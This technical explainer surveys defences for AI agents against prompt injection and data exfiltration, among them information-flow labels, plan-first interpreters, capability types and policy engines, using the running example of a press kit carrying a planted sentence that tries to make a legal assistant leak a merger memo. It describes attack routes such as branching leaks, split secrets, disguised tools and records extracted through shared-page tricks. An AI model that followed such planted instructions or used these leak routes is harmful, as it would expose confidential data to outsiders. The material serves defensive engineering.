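An AWS tutorial, reprinted in HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, sets out rules for a private bank's trading agent, including a $60,000 limit per session, a recent market price before each trade, and an adviser's approval for any trade over $25,000. It writes each rule as a separate `permit`. Cedar needs only one true `permit`, so a $30,000 trade with a fresh price passes without approval. The bank needs `forbid` rules, or one `permit` that contains every condition.

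Another rule in the tutorial is backwards. It should stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact from the adviser, but as printed, it permits trades unless there has been contact in the last 15 minutes. A solver that handled temporal conditions could find a counterexample that exposes either mistake. Without one, the team has to replay test sessions, or run new rules in `LOG_ONLY` mode and read the decisions.

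AWS may be closing this gap with Greenlight, a service in preview since December. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), it finds conflicting rules and paths to resources an agent should not reach, and can deploy rules to both AgentCore's gateway and Strands Box. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports that Greenlight searches combinations of tool calls and returns a counterexample when one breaks a rule. Its proofs cover only the rules and systems that the company has modelled, and it is unclear whether it can analyse `when temporal` conditions.

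### Several agents sharing one budget

Dogwood does not add up totals across sessions, so it cannot enforce a budget that several agents share. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026), a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits, and two agents each ask to transfer one more. Both checks use the total of 9 and pass, so the team ends up spending 11. Peng and Wu call this stale authorization, because the facts behind a decision change before the action takes effect.

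Their system, MasuGate, aims for a property called policy-state serializability. It requires that the outcome could also have come from handling the requests one at a time, in some order, with each decision based on up-to-date facts. If Sᵢ is the shared state, such as the amount spent, just before request rᵢ, then

decisionᵢ = policy(rᵢ, Sᵢ),

and the state changes only if the decision is "allow". The order must also respect real time, so a request that starts after another has finished comes later.

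Each tool's developer declares which shared facts the tool reads or changes. MasuGate locks those facts before evaluating a policy and holds the lock until the action has taken effect. Two transfers from the same team's budget therefore run one at a time, while transfers by different teams can run together. The rules stay in a separate policy file, as with Cedar.

In one test, 256 simultaneous transfers drew on a budget with room for 50. MasuGate allowed exactly 50, as did a single lock around every transfer and a hand-written database transaction. Cedar allowed about 81 on average because of how the calling program used it. The program looked up the total beforehand, and nothing kept that total current between the check and the transfer. MasuGate was faster than the single lock when each transfer took 10 milliseconds, completing 86 a second compared with 53. For instant transfers, the single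 lock was slightly faster.

Human approval makes the delay between decision and action much longer. Peng and Wu had some transfers wait one second for approval while others drew on the same budget. When MasuGate checked the budget again after approval, every approved transfer failed because other transfers had already spent the money. When it reserved the money at the start, they all went through, but fewer unrelated transfers finished during the wait once many teams were active.

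Peng and Wu also compared MasuGate with two other systems for governing agents, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent, on a simulated purchasing workflow. Out of 256 attempted purchases, MasuGate completed about 71 on average, all of them valid. Microsoft's toolkit completed 72, of which 59 were valid, and Omnigent completed 108, of which 66 were valid. Scripts made all the requests without a language model, so the test measures how the systems handle timing, not how they handle an agent under attack.

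The legal team would gain little from MasuGate. Its shared state could record that some agent has opened the memo. A rule based on that record would stop the afternoon session from emailing the morning's summary, but it would also stop every other agent on the team from emailing outsiders. Unlike a database entry, an email also cannot be part of a database transaction. Peng and Wu leave protecting such outside actions to future work.

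### Rules about what tools do

Dogwood rules refer to tools by name, so whoever writes them has to know which tools can read secrets and which can send data out. If the team installed a text-formatting tool that secretly uploaded its input, the rule on `send_email` would not cover that tool.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) bases its rules on each tool's behaviour instead. The system collects evidence from the tool's description, its operating-system calls, a trial run with simulated effects and, if available, its source code. It turns this evidence into facts such as "has network access". The rules are written in Answer Set Programming, a logic language in which a solver works out what follows from the facts. One rule might deny network access after any tool has read sensitive data, whatever the tools are called.

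ToolGuardian first decides whether to admit a tool. Ravindran and Deochake tested this step on eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions of them with the same descriptions. The best configuration was right 88% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.86 for denials. (F1 combines the share of denials that were correct with the share of malicious tools that were denied.) If every verdict was either "admit" or "deny", those figures mean it missed two malicious tools and blocked no harmless ones. Adding evidence from source code exposed more risky behaviour, but also made the system block more harmless tools.

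A second set of rules decides individual calls during a task. These rules made no mistakes on 20 test scenarios, some of which combined harmless-looking calls into a harmful sequence. A hand-written program and a language model given the same facts and policy also made no mistakes, so the scenarios were too easy to show which method is best. Removing the rules about combinations made the results substantially worse, which is better evidence that checking each call separately is not enough.

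Knowing what each tool does would help the legal team find every way information can leave the company, but it would not help with Dana's email. The memo is sensitive and `send_email` can reach outside recipients, so a rule against using them together would block the same clean emails as the Dogwood rule.

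## Labels that follow the data

To let the assistant email the press kit but not the memo, regardless of which it reads first, a system has to know which documents went into the body of the email. Two systems published in 2025, FIDES from Microsoft researchers and CaMeL from Google researchers and colleagues, do this by labelling each piece of data.

Both follow the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). One model plans the task and calls the tools. Another, the quarantined model, reads untrusted text and has no tools, so it cannot act on instructions planted in that text.

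### Labels and checks in FIDES

In FIDES, each label has two parts. One is integrity, either trusted or untrusted. The other is a set of permitted readers, which is more precise than a choice between "confidential" and "public". The memo's label is (trusted, legal team) and the press kit's is (untrusted, everyone). Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine two labels by the rule

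(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ∧ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂),

where i₁ ∧ i₂ is "trusted" only if both parts are trusted. Text made from both documents is therefore (untrusted, legal team), because only the team may read both of them.

Before each tool call, ordinary code in the agent loop compares the labels with a rule for that tool. For `send_email(to, body)`, the legal team could require that

- the planner chose the call and the address in a trusted context, and
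- recipients ⊆ readers(body).

The body itself may be untrusted, since Dana asked to send a document that an outside agency edited.

A simple planner with these checks would still fail at Dana's task, because its whole context has one label and everything it writes after reading both documents inherits that label.

FIDES keeps the context's label low by hiding data from the planner. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name as a tool argument, and the loop replaces it with the contents, which keep their own label. The planner can also call `query_llm`, which passes a question and some variables to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable. The answer's label combines the labels of the context and of every variable used.

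| Planner's call | Label of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `read_document("merger-memo")` | trusted, legal team | stored as `#memo` |
| `query_llm("Summarise", #memo)` | trusted, legal team | stored as `#summary` |
| `save_note(#summary)` | trusted, legal team | allow: only the team reads the notes |
| `read_document("press-kit")` | untrusted, everyone | stored as `#kit` |
| `send_email("journalist@news.example", #kit)` | body: untrusted, everyone | allow: the journalist may read the body |

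The planner has read only Dana's request and some variable names, so its context stays at (trusted, everyone) and the order of the steps no longer matters. The assistant can also greet the journalist by name, which the exact-match exception in the Dogwood rule did not permit. It asks the quarantined model to write a short email that includes `#kit`, and the result is still readable by everyone.

The planted sentence has few ways to do harm. If the planner doesn't read it, the press kit goes out with the sentence still in it. If the planner opens the variable with a tool called `inspect`, the planner's context becomes untrusted and the next `send_email` fails the integrity condition. If the planner gives the quarantined model both documents, only the team may read the answer, so sending it to the journalist fails the reader condition. The sentence can still corrupt what the quarantined model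 writes about the press kit. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the model to produce an empty summary.

Their tests used a weaker version of the hiding rule that created variables only for untrusted data, so a trusted document like the memo would have entered the planner's context. The planner could still have sent the press kit as `#kit`, but anything it wrote after reading the memo would have counted as readable only by the team.

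### CaMeL's plan in code

In CaMeL, the planning model writes the whole plan as a program before anyone opens a document. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the program as restricted Python and its execution by a special interpreter. For Dana's request, the plan might be:

```
memo = read_document("merger-memo")
summary = quarantined_llm("Summarise this memo", memo)
save_note(summary)
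kit = read_document("press-kit")
send_email("journalist@news.example", kit)
```

The interpreter runs these lines, calls the tools and gives every value two tags. *Sources* records where the value came from, and *Readers* records who may see it. CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", but they are labels in the sense used here and do not themselves permit a program to do anything.

| Value | Sources | Readers |
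|---|---|---|
| `"journalist@news.example"` | Dana's request | everyone |
| `memo` | the merger memo | legal team |
| `summary` | Dana's request, the merger memo | legal team |
| `kit` | the press kit | everyone |

At each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that receives the arguments with their tags and returns "allow" or "deny". The legal team's policy for email could be:

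```
def send_email_policy(to, body):
    if to.sources == {"user"} and body.readable_by(to.value):
        return "allow"
    return "deny"
```

The press kit passes because Dana supplied the address and the journalist may read the kit. An email whose body was `memo`, `summary` or anything computed from them would fail because the journalist is not an allowed reader. The planted sentence cannot add a line to the plan, because the planning model finished writing the plan before the interpreter opened the press kit.

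The address check matters if Dana asks the assistant to send the kit "to the press contact named in it". The quarantined model then extracts the address from the kit, which the agency edited. The address therefore has the kit as a source, and the policy denies the call. The same check would catch the account number on the fraudulent invoice. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can ask the user to confirm such a call instead of blocking it.

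FIDES is more flexible when a task depends on what a document says. Its planner chooses one step at a time, so it can get a yes-or-no answer about the press kit from the quarantined model and use it to choose the next step. CaMeL's planner has to write an `if` for that question in advance. Neither design suits a request to "do what this file says", because both prevent the agent from obeying untrusted text.

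### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark that Progent and Muruaga also used, contains 97 user tasks across its workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments. Each planted instruction tells the agent to carry out a task the attacker chose. Researchers report the share of attacks that succeed and the share of user tasks that the agent completes, which is called utility.

Costa and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker's task in the same environment. They used an attack in which the planted text names the tools to call. An undefended GPT-4o agent carried out 152 of the attacks. With its checks switched on, FIDES carried out none, and neither did the simple planner with one label for its whole context. The hiding of data therefore contributed nothing to security in this test. It did improve utility:

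| GPT-4o agent, no attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| One context label, checks on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks, the simple planner 42% and FIDES 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the simple planner grew to 16 points. The paper also reports a loss of only 6.3 points against an undefended agent, but that figure comes from runs with o1 and the checks turned off, so it includes the loss from handling variables but not the loss from refused calls.

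Many of the refusals were correct under the rules. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks require the planner to choose its actions based on what it reads, for example, to pay a bill according to instructions in a file.

Two choices helped produce FIDES's perfect security score. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. AgentDojo's own scoring also counted three successful attacks on FIDES, which the researchers discounted after inspecting them by hand. They did so partly because AgentDojo counts some blocked calls as successes, and partly because their policies allowed some of what the attacker wanted. The second reason is consistent with what FIDES promises, but it means that "no successful attacks" depends on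 the policies being right.

For CaMeL, published results disagree. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. Li, Wang and colleagues got worse results when they ran it with newer models, as a comparison for their own defence, in *PACE* (2026). Their table gives the success rate of the most effective type of attack, followed by utility:

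| Agent | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | gpt-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.0% / 62.6% | 99.8% / 75.7% | 100% / 73.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.3% / 35.1% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 36.1% / 57.0% |
| PACE | 0.0% / 59.7% | 5.1% / 75.3% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

The loss of 16 to 27 points in utility is believable, since FIDES loses more. The attack rates are harder to believe, because a planner that never reads untrusted text should not carry out a third of the attacks unless the policies permit them or the scoring counts something else. The same study ran FIDES with Qwen on a web-browsing benchmark, where it completed no tasks and let through about twice as many attacks as the undefended agent. A defence that only refuses calls should not increase the number of successful attacks, so the versions tested may not have worked as their designers intended.

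PACE lets the planner read untrusted text and runs two checks just before each call. One traces recorded data from its sources to the call, and the other, an authorisation check, compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorises. For Dana's request, an email to anyone but the journalist would fail the authorisation check. The tracing detects a memo pasted into the body, or put through one of a fixed set of encodings, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it misses paraphrases, translations and secrets split into fragments. They proved their guarantee for a strict configuration and tested a looser one, which can allow a call that the tracing blocked if the authorisation check approves it.

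### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES's checks can enforce explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Suppose the agent has made a particular sequence of calls, and let g be the effect of that sequence on stored data, including outgoing messages. Explicit secrecy requires that for any two starting states d₁ and d₂ with the same public data,

g(d₁) and g(d₂) also have the same public data.

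Here g stays fixed. The definition covers whether these calls would have sent something different if the memo had been different, but not whether the agent would have made different calls.

Suppose Dana asks the assistant to send the journalist the press kit if the merger is going ahead and last year's brochure if it is not. The planner has the quarantined model answer yes or no from `#memo`, inspects the answer and emails the corresponding document. Both documents are public, so the body passes the reader check, but the journalist learns whether the merger is going ahead. Assistant C, described earlier, leaked information in the same way through its greetings. Explicit secrecy ignores this kind of leak, as well as signals such as the timing of calls.

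The researchers judged noninterference too restrictive, because enforcing it would essentially mean banning outside messages after any confidential read, as the Dogwood rule does. It may be less restrictive than they suggest, because a memo hidden in a variable has not reached the planner. The team could also require that the journalist be a permitted reader of the planner's *context* as well as of the body. Dana's original task would still go through, but the conditional one would fail because inspecting the answer makes the context readable only by the team.

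In CaMeL, the equivalent leak occurs when an `if` in the plan tests a value from the memo and sends an email in one branch. To stop it, the interpreter has to add the tested value's label to everything inside the branch, and the email policy has to check that label. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's protection in general depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete, because no single flow rule covers all tools.

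*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) provides a formal model in which a CaMeL-style agent can be written as a small program. In the model, changing data labeled "untrusted" cannot change any value that tests as trusted. If the email policy requires the address to test as trusted, no edit to the press kit can change where the email goes. The result covers agents written in the calculus, so a company running another implementation still has to trust that its interpreter behaves the same way.

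### SPA checks the whole plan first

SPA, the system that Girrens and Wang built, handles branches before any tool runs. Its planner writes one complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, and a checker works through the plan with a label for each value. It also keeps a label called pc for the decisions that led to the current step. For a step that uses x₁, …, xₙ, the label to check is

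label(step) = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ).

Information may flow from a source s to a destination d only if

C(s) ⊑ C(d) and I(d) ⊑ I(s),

where C is confidentiality, I is integrity and ⊑ means "is no higher than". Inside a branch that tests a value from the memo, pc is confidential, so any email to the journalist in that branch fails, even one with a public body. SPA then rejects the entire plan. It can do what Schneider showed a run-time monitor cannot, because it examines every branch of the program, including those that will not run.

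SPA also keeps labels from one request to the next by storing each result with its label and a description. When Dana returns in the afternoon, the planner sees only the description. If the new plan retrieves the morning's summary, the confidential label returns with it, and an email containing the summary fails the check. The Dogwood rule could not catch such an email because its history ended with the session. The team's notebook lies outside SPA's store, so an administrator has to declare that the tool for reading notes returns confidential data.

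Integrity is the difficulty for Dana's task because SPA sets one minimum integrity level for all of a tool's arguments. If `send_email` requires trusted input, SPA blocks the agent from sending the press kit. If `send_email` accepts untrusted input, SPA also allows an address taken from the press kit. Girrens and Wang suggest separate requirements for each argument as future work.

In AgentDojo tests with gpt-5.4-nano, planning first without label checks allowed 0.4% of 949 attacks and completed 53% of tasks. Adding label checks cut successful attacks to zero but also cut completed tasks to 29%, mostly because plans passed untrusted results to tools that required trusted input. Nearly all the protection therefore came from writing the plan before reading anything. However, the test favors plan-first systems because most of its attacks try to give the agent new instructions. A fixed plan would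 not stop an attack that puts a false account number on an invoice, which only the label checks would catch.

Girrens and Wang also turned the AgentDojo tasks into conversations of up to five requests. Adding labels lowered attack success from 0.3% to 0.2% and utility from 62.5% to 35.3%. They say that the attack barely tested delayed injection through stored data, so these runs are weak evidence for the part of SPA that is new.

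### Labels that only rise

Combining labels can only make them stricter, so over a long task the agent can send less and less of its data, a problem researchers call label creep. PACE's tests show how severe it can be. On a sample of AgentDojo cases with Qwen, an undefended agent completed 76.8% of tasks, compared with 13.6% with only the data-tracing check and 64.6% with only the authorisation check. Each check alone reduced successful attacks from 37.4% to zero.

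A company can reduce label creep by designing its agents differently, for instance by giving fewer of them access to confidential data. Gregory, Domico and colleagues used a simulator to vary the number of agents, their roles and the connections between them (*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). Some designs lost less utility, but none could fully prevent the loss. They conclude that agents also need a way to lower labels.

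One approach is to estimate which inputs influenced the model's output and drop the labels of the others. Costa and colleagues describe earlier work that finds a subset of the context that gives a similar answer, then has the model regenerate the answer from that subset alone. The new answer can safely have the subset's label because the model generated it without the rest of the context.

*Sightline* (2026) estimates the flows without generating the answer again. With a Qwen3-8B agent, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels at an episode miss rate of 3.9%. That miss rate may be acceptable for integrity, where other checks still limit what an attacker can do. For the merger memo, a missed flow means the memo can leave with a public label.

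### Who may lower a label

Deliberately lowering a label is called declassification when the data are secret and endorsement when they are untrusted. Dana might need to send the agreed price from the memo to the other company's lawyers, which requires declassification. Confirming that an address in the press kit belongs to the journalist would be endorsement.

FIDES offers two ways to release data. One is to drop the reader check and keep the integrity check, so that confidential data can leave only through a call that the planner chose in a trusted context. Dana's request about the price would then work, and the attack through the planted sentence would still fail. This is a form of *robust declassification*, in which an attacker cannot influence the decision to release data. It does not prevent honest mistakes, such as the planner attaching the whole memo when Dana asked for one figure.

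The other way is to limit how much information an answer can carry. FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a fixed list, and it records that type in the label. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer where it would refuse free text. This works best against injection, because a yes-or-no answer about the press kit has little room for an instruction. It is riskier for secrets, because the type limits each answer but not the number of answers. A series of 128 yes-or-no answers could still reveal a 128-bit key, so such a policy should also limit how many are allowed.

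*Agent libOS* (2026) limits each release approval to a single use. The approval covers one sender, one recipient, one exact text and the current versions of the source documents. If Dana approves an email that gives the price, and the model then adds a sentence, the approval no longer applies. This makes each approval meaningful but requires more of them.

In the legal team's case, Dana is allowed to read the memo, but the partner in charge of the merger decides who outside the team learns the price, so Dana may not be the right person to ask. FlowSeal, a system from September 2026, asks the owner of the data instead. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a defense for personal assistants that outsiders try to trick into revealing private records. In one of the paper's attacks, the outsider shares a page and asks the assistant to fill in "its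 section". In another, the outsider lists true and false facts and asks the assistant to delete the wrong ones, so the remaining entries confirm the secret.

With a defence written into the assistant's prompt, the shared-page attack extracted 52.2% of the sensitive items and the deletion-request attack extracted 75.6%. FlowSeal reduced these rates to 0.5% and 2.3%. Its interceptor runs outside the model and checks every outgoing write. Once the assistant has read a protected record, any write to an unknown recipient goes to a separate model. That model receives only the protected records and the proposed text, and returns "safe" or "blocked". If it blocks the write, the assistant can ask the owner for consent.

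Shim and colleagues also replaced the separate model with a fixed answer:

| Checker | Items leaked to the shared page | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always blocks | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Always allows | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Separate model decides | 0.5% | 72.4% |

The zero is partly due to the test, in which every recipient was unknown and the owners ignored requests for consent. Even so, strict labels that nobody could lower left the assistant unable to do anything useful for outsiders. When owners were willing to consent, FlowSeal still delivered only 32.7% of the records they would have released, compared with 61% to 86% for four other defences.

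According to FlowSeal's proof, protected data can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the separate model wrongly answers "safe". For the legal team, that model would probably pass the clean press kit after a confidential read and catch a paraphrase of the memo. But it would also read the sentence planted in the press kit, and Shim and colleagues did not test prompt injection, which they leave to other defences. They also note that an attacker could split one secret across several writes that each look harmless.

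### Who assigns the labels

Every guarantee above assumes that the labels are right when data enter the system. Costa and colleagues expect companies to attach labels to their data or infer them. FIDES treats an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, though someone may since have forwarded the message to others. The legal team could take labels from the register that marks the memo as confidential. If a colleague types the merger price into a document that nobody marks, the price gets a public label and no later check will stop it from leaking.

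Tools cause a similar problem because most return text without labels. Treating all of it as secret and untrusted is safe but brings label creep back. *APPA* (2026) lets a registered component, such as a classifier, assign a label when the agent needs one, within a limit the administrator set in advance. This limit is meant to stop an unreliable classifier from labeling secret data as public. APPA's proof still assumes that the component never gives a looser label than a careful person would.

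### When a model rewrites text

FIDES and SPA treat a model as a black box, so whatever the quarantined model writes gets the combined label of everything it read. A paraphrase of the memo, a translation, or a single word therefore stays confidential, as Denning's rule requires. The rule also makes unrelated text confidential, such as a weather report the model wrote while the memo was in its context.

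A detector that compares the texts themselves might mark less. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt, NeuroTaint, which reviews an agent's logs after a run. It looks first for a unique marker that it planted in the source, then for shared strings, then for similar meaning, and finally for one passage of a long document that resembles part of the outgoing text. If it finds nothing, it asks a model whether the agent would still have made the call had the source contained something neutral. This resembles swapping the memo for another one, except that a model predicts the outcome without rerunning the agent.

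Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios that they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, information from an outside source influenced a sensitive call. In the other half, the source and the call were both present but unconnected. They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES, which relied mainly on labels for tools and known paths between them.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline |
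|---|---|---|
| Real flows found (of 200) | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms (of 200) | 16 | 106 |
| F1 score | 0.928 | 0.522 |
| Rewritten text found (of 85) | 75 | 40 |
| Influence on a decision only (of 40) | 37 | 17 |

The baseline's 106 false alarms are label creep, which is expected from a rule that assumes a flow wherever one is possible. Its 92 misses are weaker evidence about FIDES itself. FIDES keeps a label on a paraphrase whatever the wording, so the real system should not lose a flow because a model rewrote it. Forty of the misses come from four frameworks in which the baseline flagged nothing, which looks like a failure to connect it to those frameworks. Some others were flows from one session to another, where the baseline kept no labels. Any system that does not store labels with the data would have the same weakness.

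NeuroTaint missed 10 of the 85 flows in which the model had reworded the source, mostly after several rounds of paraphrase. An attacker who can choose the wording and try again would probably evade detection more often than these fixed scenarios did. NeuroTaint also works only after the email has been sent. It could help the legal team find out which document leaked, or show where cautious labels block harmless work, but it is too unreliable to decide whether the memo may be sent.

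### Flow rules inside a database

Labels can be much more precise when a database transforms the data, because a query's operations are known and a system can use them to work out exactly which rows contributed to each row of the answer. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) uses this row-level tracking in FlowGuard, a policy language for the queries that agents write.

Suppose the legal team keeps its deals in a database and lets a press assistant publish the average deal value for each quarter. If only one deal closed in a quarter, the average is that deal's price. A Cedar rule at the gateway could not tell how many deals lie behind each average. The team could adapt one of FlowGuard's example policies:

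```
POLICY OVER deals
DIMENSION users
CONSTRAINT users.id = current_user and
  not (users.role = 'press' and count(distinct deal_id) < 3)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

`POLICY OVER` applies the rule to every query that uses the `deals` table, and `DIMENSION` brings in another table, here to look up the user's role. The database checks the constraint against the source rows for each result row. If the press assistant asks for an average that uses fewer than three deals, `KILL ROW` removes that result row and the database returns the others. `KILL QUERY` would reject the whole query.

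FlowGuard enforces this by rewriting the query before the database runs it. It adds a count of deals to the step that computes the average, then adds a final step that removes any lines that break the policy. The database therefore doesn't have to record the history of every row, which usually adds the most overhead. In an early test on part of a standard set of business queries, with one policy that required at least 1,500 contributing rows, the rewriting added almost no time to most queries. Two methods that record row history had at least ten times as much overhead.

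The language can also restrict which rows an agent reads. One policy removes any row derived from unsanitised text, to keep planted instructions out of the prompt. The language can check updates too, for example by allowing a user's status to change only from "created" to "verified".

FlowGuard's protection ends when the answer leaves the database, because it tracks which rows contributed to the answer but not what a model does with the text afterward. Each policy also checks one query at a time. If the press assistant asks for the total value of four deals and then for the total of three of them, both answers satisfy the rule, and subtracting the second from the first gives the value of the fourth deal.

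## Types that reject leaking code before it runs

FIDES and CaMeL check labels while the agent's calls run. SPA checks a complete plan before it runs, but the plan must be written in SPA's own small language. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that does this early check on code in a full programming language, Scala. The agent writes short programs and submits them through MCP like any other tool call. The Scala compiler checks each program, and only those that pass will run.

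The check relies on types, which describe values (`String` describes text, for example) and let compilers catch mistakes like adding a number to a date. TACIT, from the Swiss university EPFL, uses an experimental Scala 3 feature called capture checking, in which types also record what a value could do to the outside world.

### Capabilities and capture sets

A capability is an ordinary value that a program must hold to perform some effect. (CaMeL uses the same word for its labels, which work differently.) Suppose the legal team's library provides an object called `mail` with a `send` method. Code can send email only if it can refer to `mail`, and only the library can create such an object.

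Holding a capability can be hard to spot, because one value can hide inside another:

```
val tell = (text: String) =>
  mail.send("journalist@news.example", text)
```

`tell` is a closure, a function that uses a variable defined outside it. Any code that receives `tell` can send email without mentioning `mail`. In ordinary Scala, `tell` has the type `String => Unit`, meaning that it takes text and returns nothing useful, so the type gives no hint of the email. Capture checking gives it the more precise type

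`String ->{mail} Unit`.

The braces contain the capture set, which lists the capabilities the value may reach. The compiler infers this set from the code and includes any capability it cannot rule out. A function with an empty capture set, written `String -> Unit`, is pure. It can compute a result from its argument, but it cannot send email, print or write to a file.

A value with a smaller capture set can be used where a program allows a larger one, but not the reverse. So if a library function requires a pure function as its argument, the compiler will reject `tell`. Odersky and colleagues call this *local purity*, the ability to require that one part of a program has no side effects while allowing them elsewhere.

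### Capabilities that end with their block

TACIT's library lends capabilities for a limited time. `requestFileSystem` opens one folder, passes a capability for it to a block of code and withdraws it when the block ends. Similar functions lend access to named commands and named web hosts. The project page, lampepfl's *TACIT*, explains how to add others, so assume that the legal team has added `requestMail` for email. An agent might try to keep the capability for later:

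```
val later = requestMail(Set("journalist@news.example")) { mail =>
  () => mail.send("journalist@news.example", "Hello")
}
```

The block returns a function that sends an email when called. That function has `mail` in its capture set, but `mail` exists only inside the block, so no type available outside the block can describe the function, and the compiler rejects the program. In Odersky and colleagues' tests, the compiler stopped an agent in the same way when it tried to return a list of open files from a `requestFileSystem` block.

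### The memo in a wrapper

An administrator tells TACIT which folders are classified. When a program reads a file from one of them, the library returns a `Classified[String]`, a wrapper around the text, in place of a plain `String`. Slightly simplified, the wrapper is

```
trait Classified[T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

Agent code can work on the wrapped contents only by passing a function to `map`. The single arrow in `map`'s type signature means that the function must be pure, and `map` wraps the result again.

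Suppose the memo and the team's notes are in a classified folder and the press kit is not. The agent's program for Dana's request could be:

```
requestFileSystem("/legal") {
  val memo = readClassified("/legal/secret/merger-memo.txt")
  val summary = chat(memo.map(text => s"Summarise this memo:\n$text"))
  writeClassified("/legal/secret/memo-summary.txt", summary)

  val kit = access("/legal/press-kit.txt").read()
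  requestMail(Set("journalist@news.example")) { mail =>
    mail.send("journalist@news.example", kit)
  }
}
```

`chat` passes text to a second model that the team trusts with the memo. `chat` accepts a `Classified[String]` and returns one, so `summary` stays wrapped and the agent never reads it. `kit` is an ordinary `String`, so the program may send it. The two halves of the task can run in either order.

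If the agent prints the press kit to check it, the planted sentence enters its prompt. The model might then write a program that tries to add the memo to the email. In the table, `to` is the journalist's address and `copy` is a variable defined outside the closure.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| `mail.send(to, memo)` | Compile error, because `send` needs a `String` |
| `mail.send(to, s"$kit $memo")` | Compiles, but the journalist receives the press kit followed by `Classified(****)` |
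| `memo.map { text => mail.send(to, text) }` | Compile error, because the closure captures `mail` |
| `memo.map { text => requestMail(Set(to)) { m => m.send(to, text) } }` | Compile error, because requesting email itself needs a capability that a pure function cannot hold |
| `memo.map { text => copy = text }` | Compile error, because the closure changes a variable outside itself |

The second attempt compiles because converting a `Classified` value to text always produces the same redacted string. The compiler rejects the others with an error, for example that the capability `mail` "cannot flow into capture set {}". Nothing in a rejected program runs, so even a harmless email on an earlier line is not sent.

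The types also stop leaks through a choice, such as assistant C's choice of greeting. A Scala program can test the memo only inside `map`, where it cannot send anything, and the chosen greeting comes out wrapped. FIDES's guarantee did not cover such leaks. Odersky and colleagues claim noninterference for these pure functions. The same restriction prevents any agent program from carrying out Dana's earlier request, in which the choice of document depends on the memo.

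### Safe mode

Ordinary Scala code can bypass these checks. A type cast can make the compiler treat a closure that sends email as pure. Scala programs can also call Java's file functions, which could read the memo as plain text without using any capability. TACIT therefore relies on safe mode, a restricted form of Scala introduced in version 3.8.3 for code from agents or other untrusted sources.

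According to Scala's *Safe Mode* page, safe mode bans casts that the compiler cannot verify, annotations that suppress its checks, a module of deliberately unsafe features, and reflection, which lets a running program look up and use code by name. It also turns on capture checking, including for changes to variables. A program can use global objects, such as Java's file functions, only if the code of those objects is safe.

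A library author sometimes needs a banned feature for a harmless purpose, such as caching results. The author can mark that code `@assumeSafe`, which makes it available to agents. The annotation isn't checked, so the author has to verify the code by other means. Scala's example is a mailer that shows the user each email and sends it only if the user agrees. The agent can't access the unrestricted mailer underneath.

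The legal team could use the same method for declassification. A function marked `@assumeSafe` could accept a wrapped email containing the agreed price, show it to the partner in charge of the merger and send it if the partner approves. TACIT has no built-in rules for such releases, and Odersky and colleagues leave adding those rules to future work.

Safe mode does not ban exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program. An exception can carry information, as when a closure deliberately fails with the memo's text as its error message. But division by zero also causes an exception, and tracking every possible failure in types would make the language unusable. TACIT instead catches exceptions at run time and can wrap the failure like any other classified value. In one version, the prompt includes a warning to agents that the error message disappears and the user may see nothing.

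The code the group had released by March 2026 did not yet use the compiler's safe mode. According to lampepfl's page, it used a validator that searched programs for forbidden patterns, and the group planned to move to the official safe mode. Pattern matching is a weaker defence because it catches only the patterns its author listed.

### What the agent can see

When a program prints a classified value, TACIT shows the real text in the user's terminal but sends only `Classified(****)` to the agent's prompt. Dana can therefore read the summary without the agent reading it. If Dana then asks how long the summary is, the agent can print `summary.map(_.length)`, which shows Dana the number and again gives the agent only `Classified(****)`.

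Wrapped values stay protected across programs within a session, while borrowed capabilities expire at the end of their block. A summary saved in a classified folder also comes back wrapped when an afternoon session reads it, which closes the gap that the Dogwood rule left. This design suits an assistant whose user is allowed to read everything it opens. An assistant for the public would need its second output channel removed.

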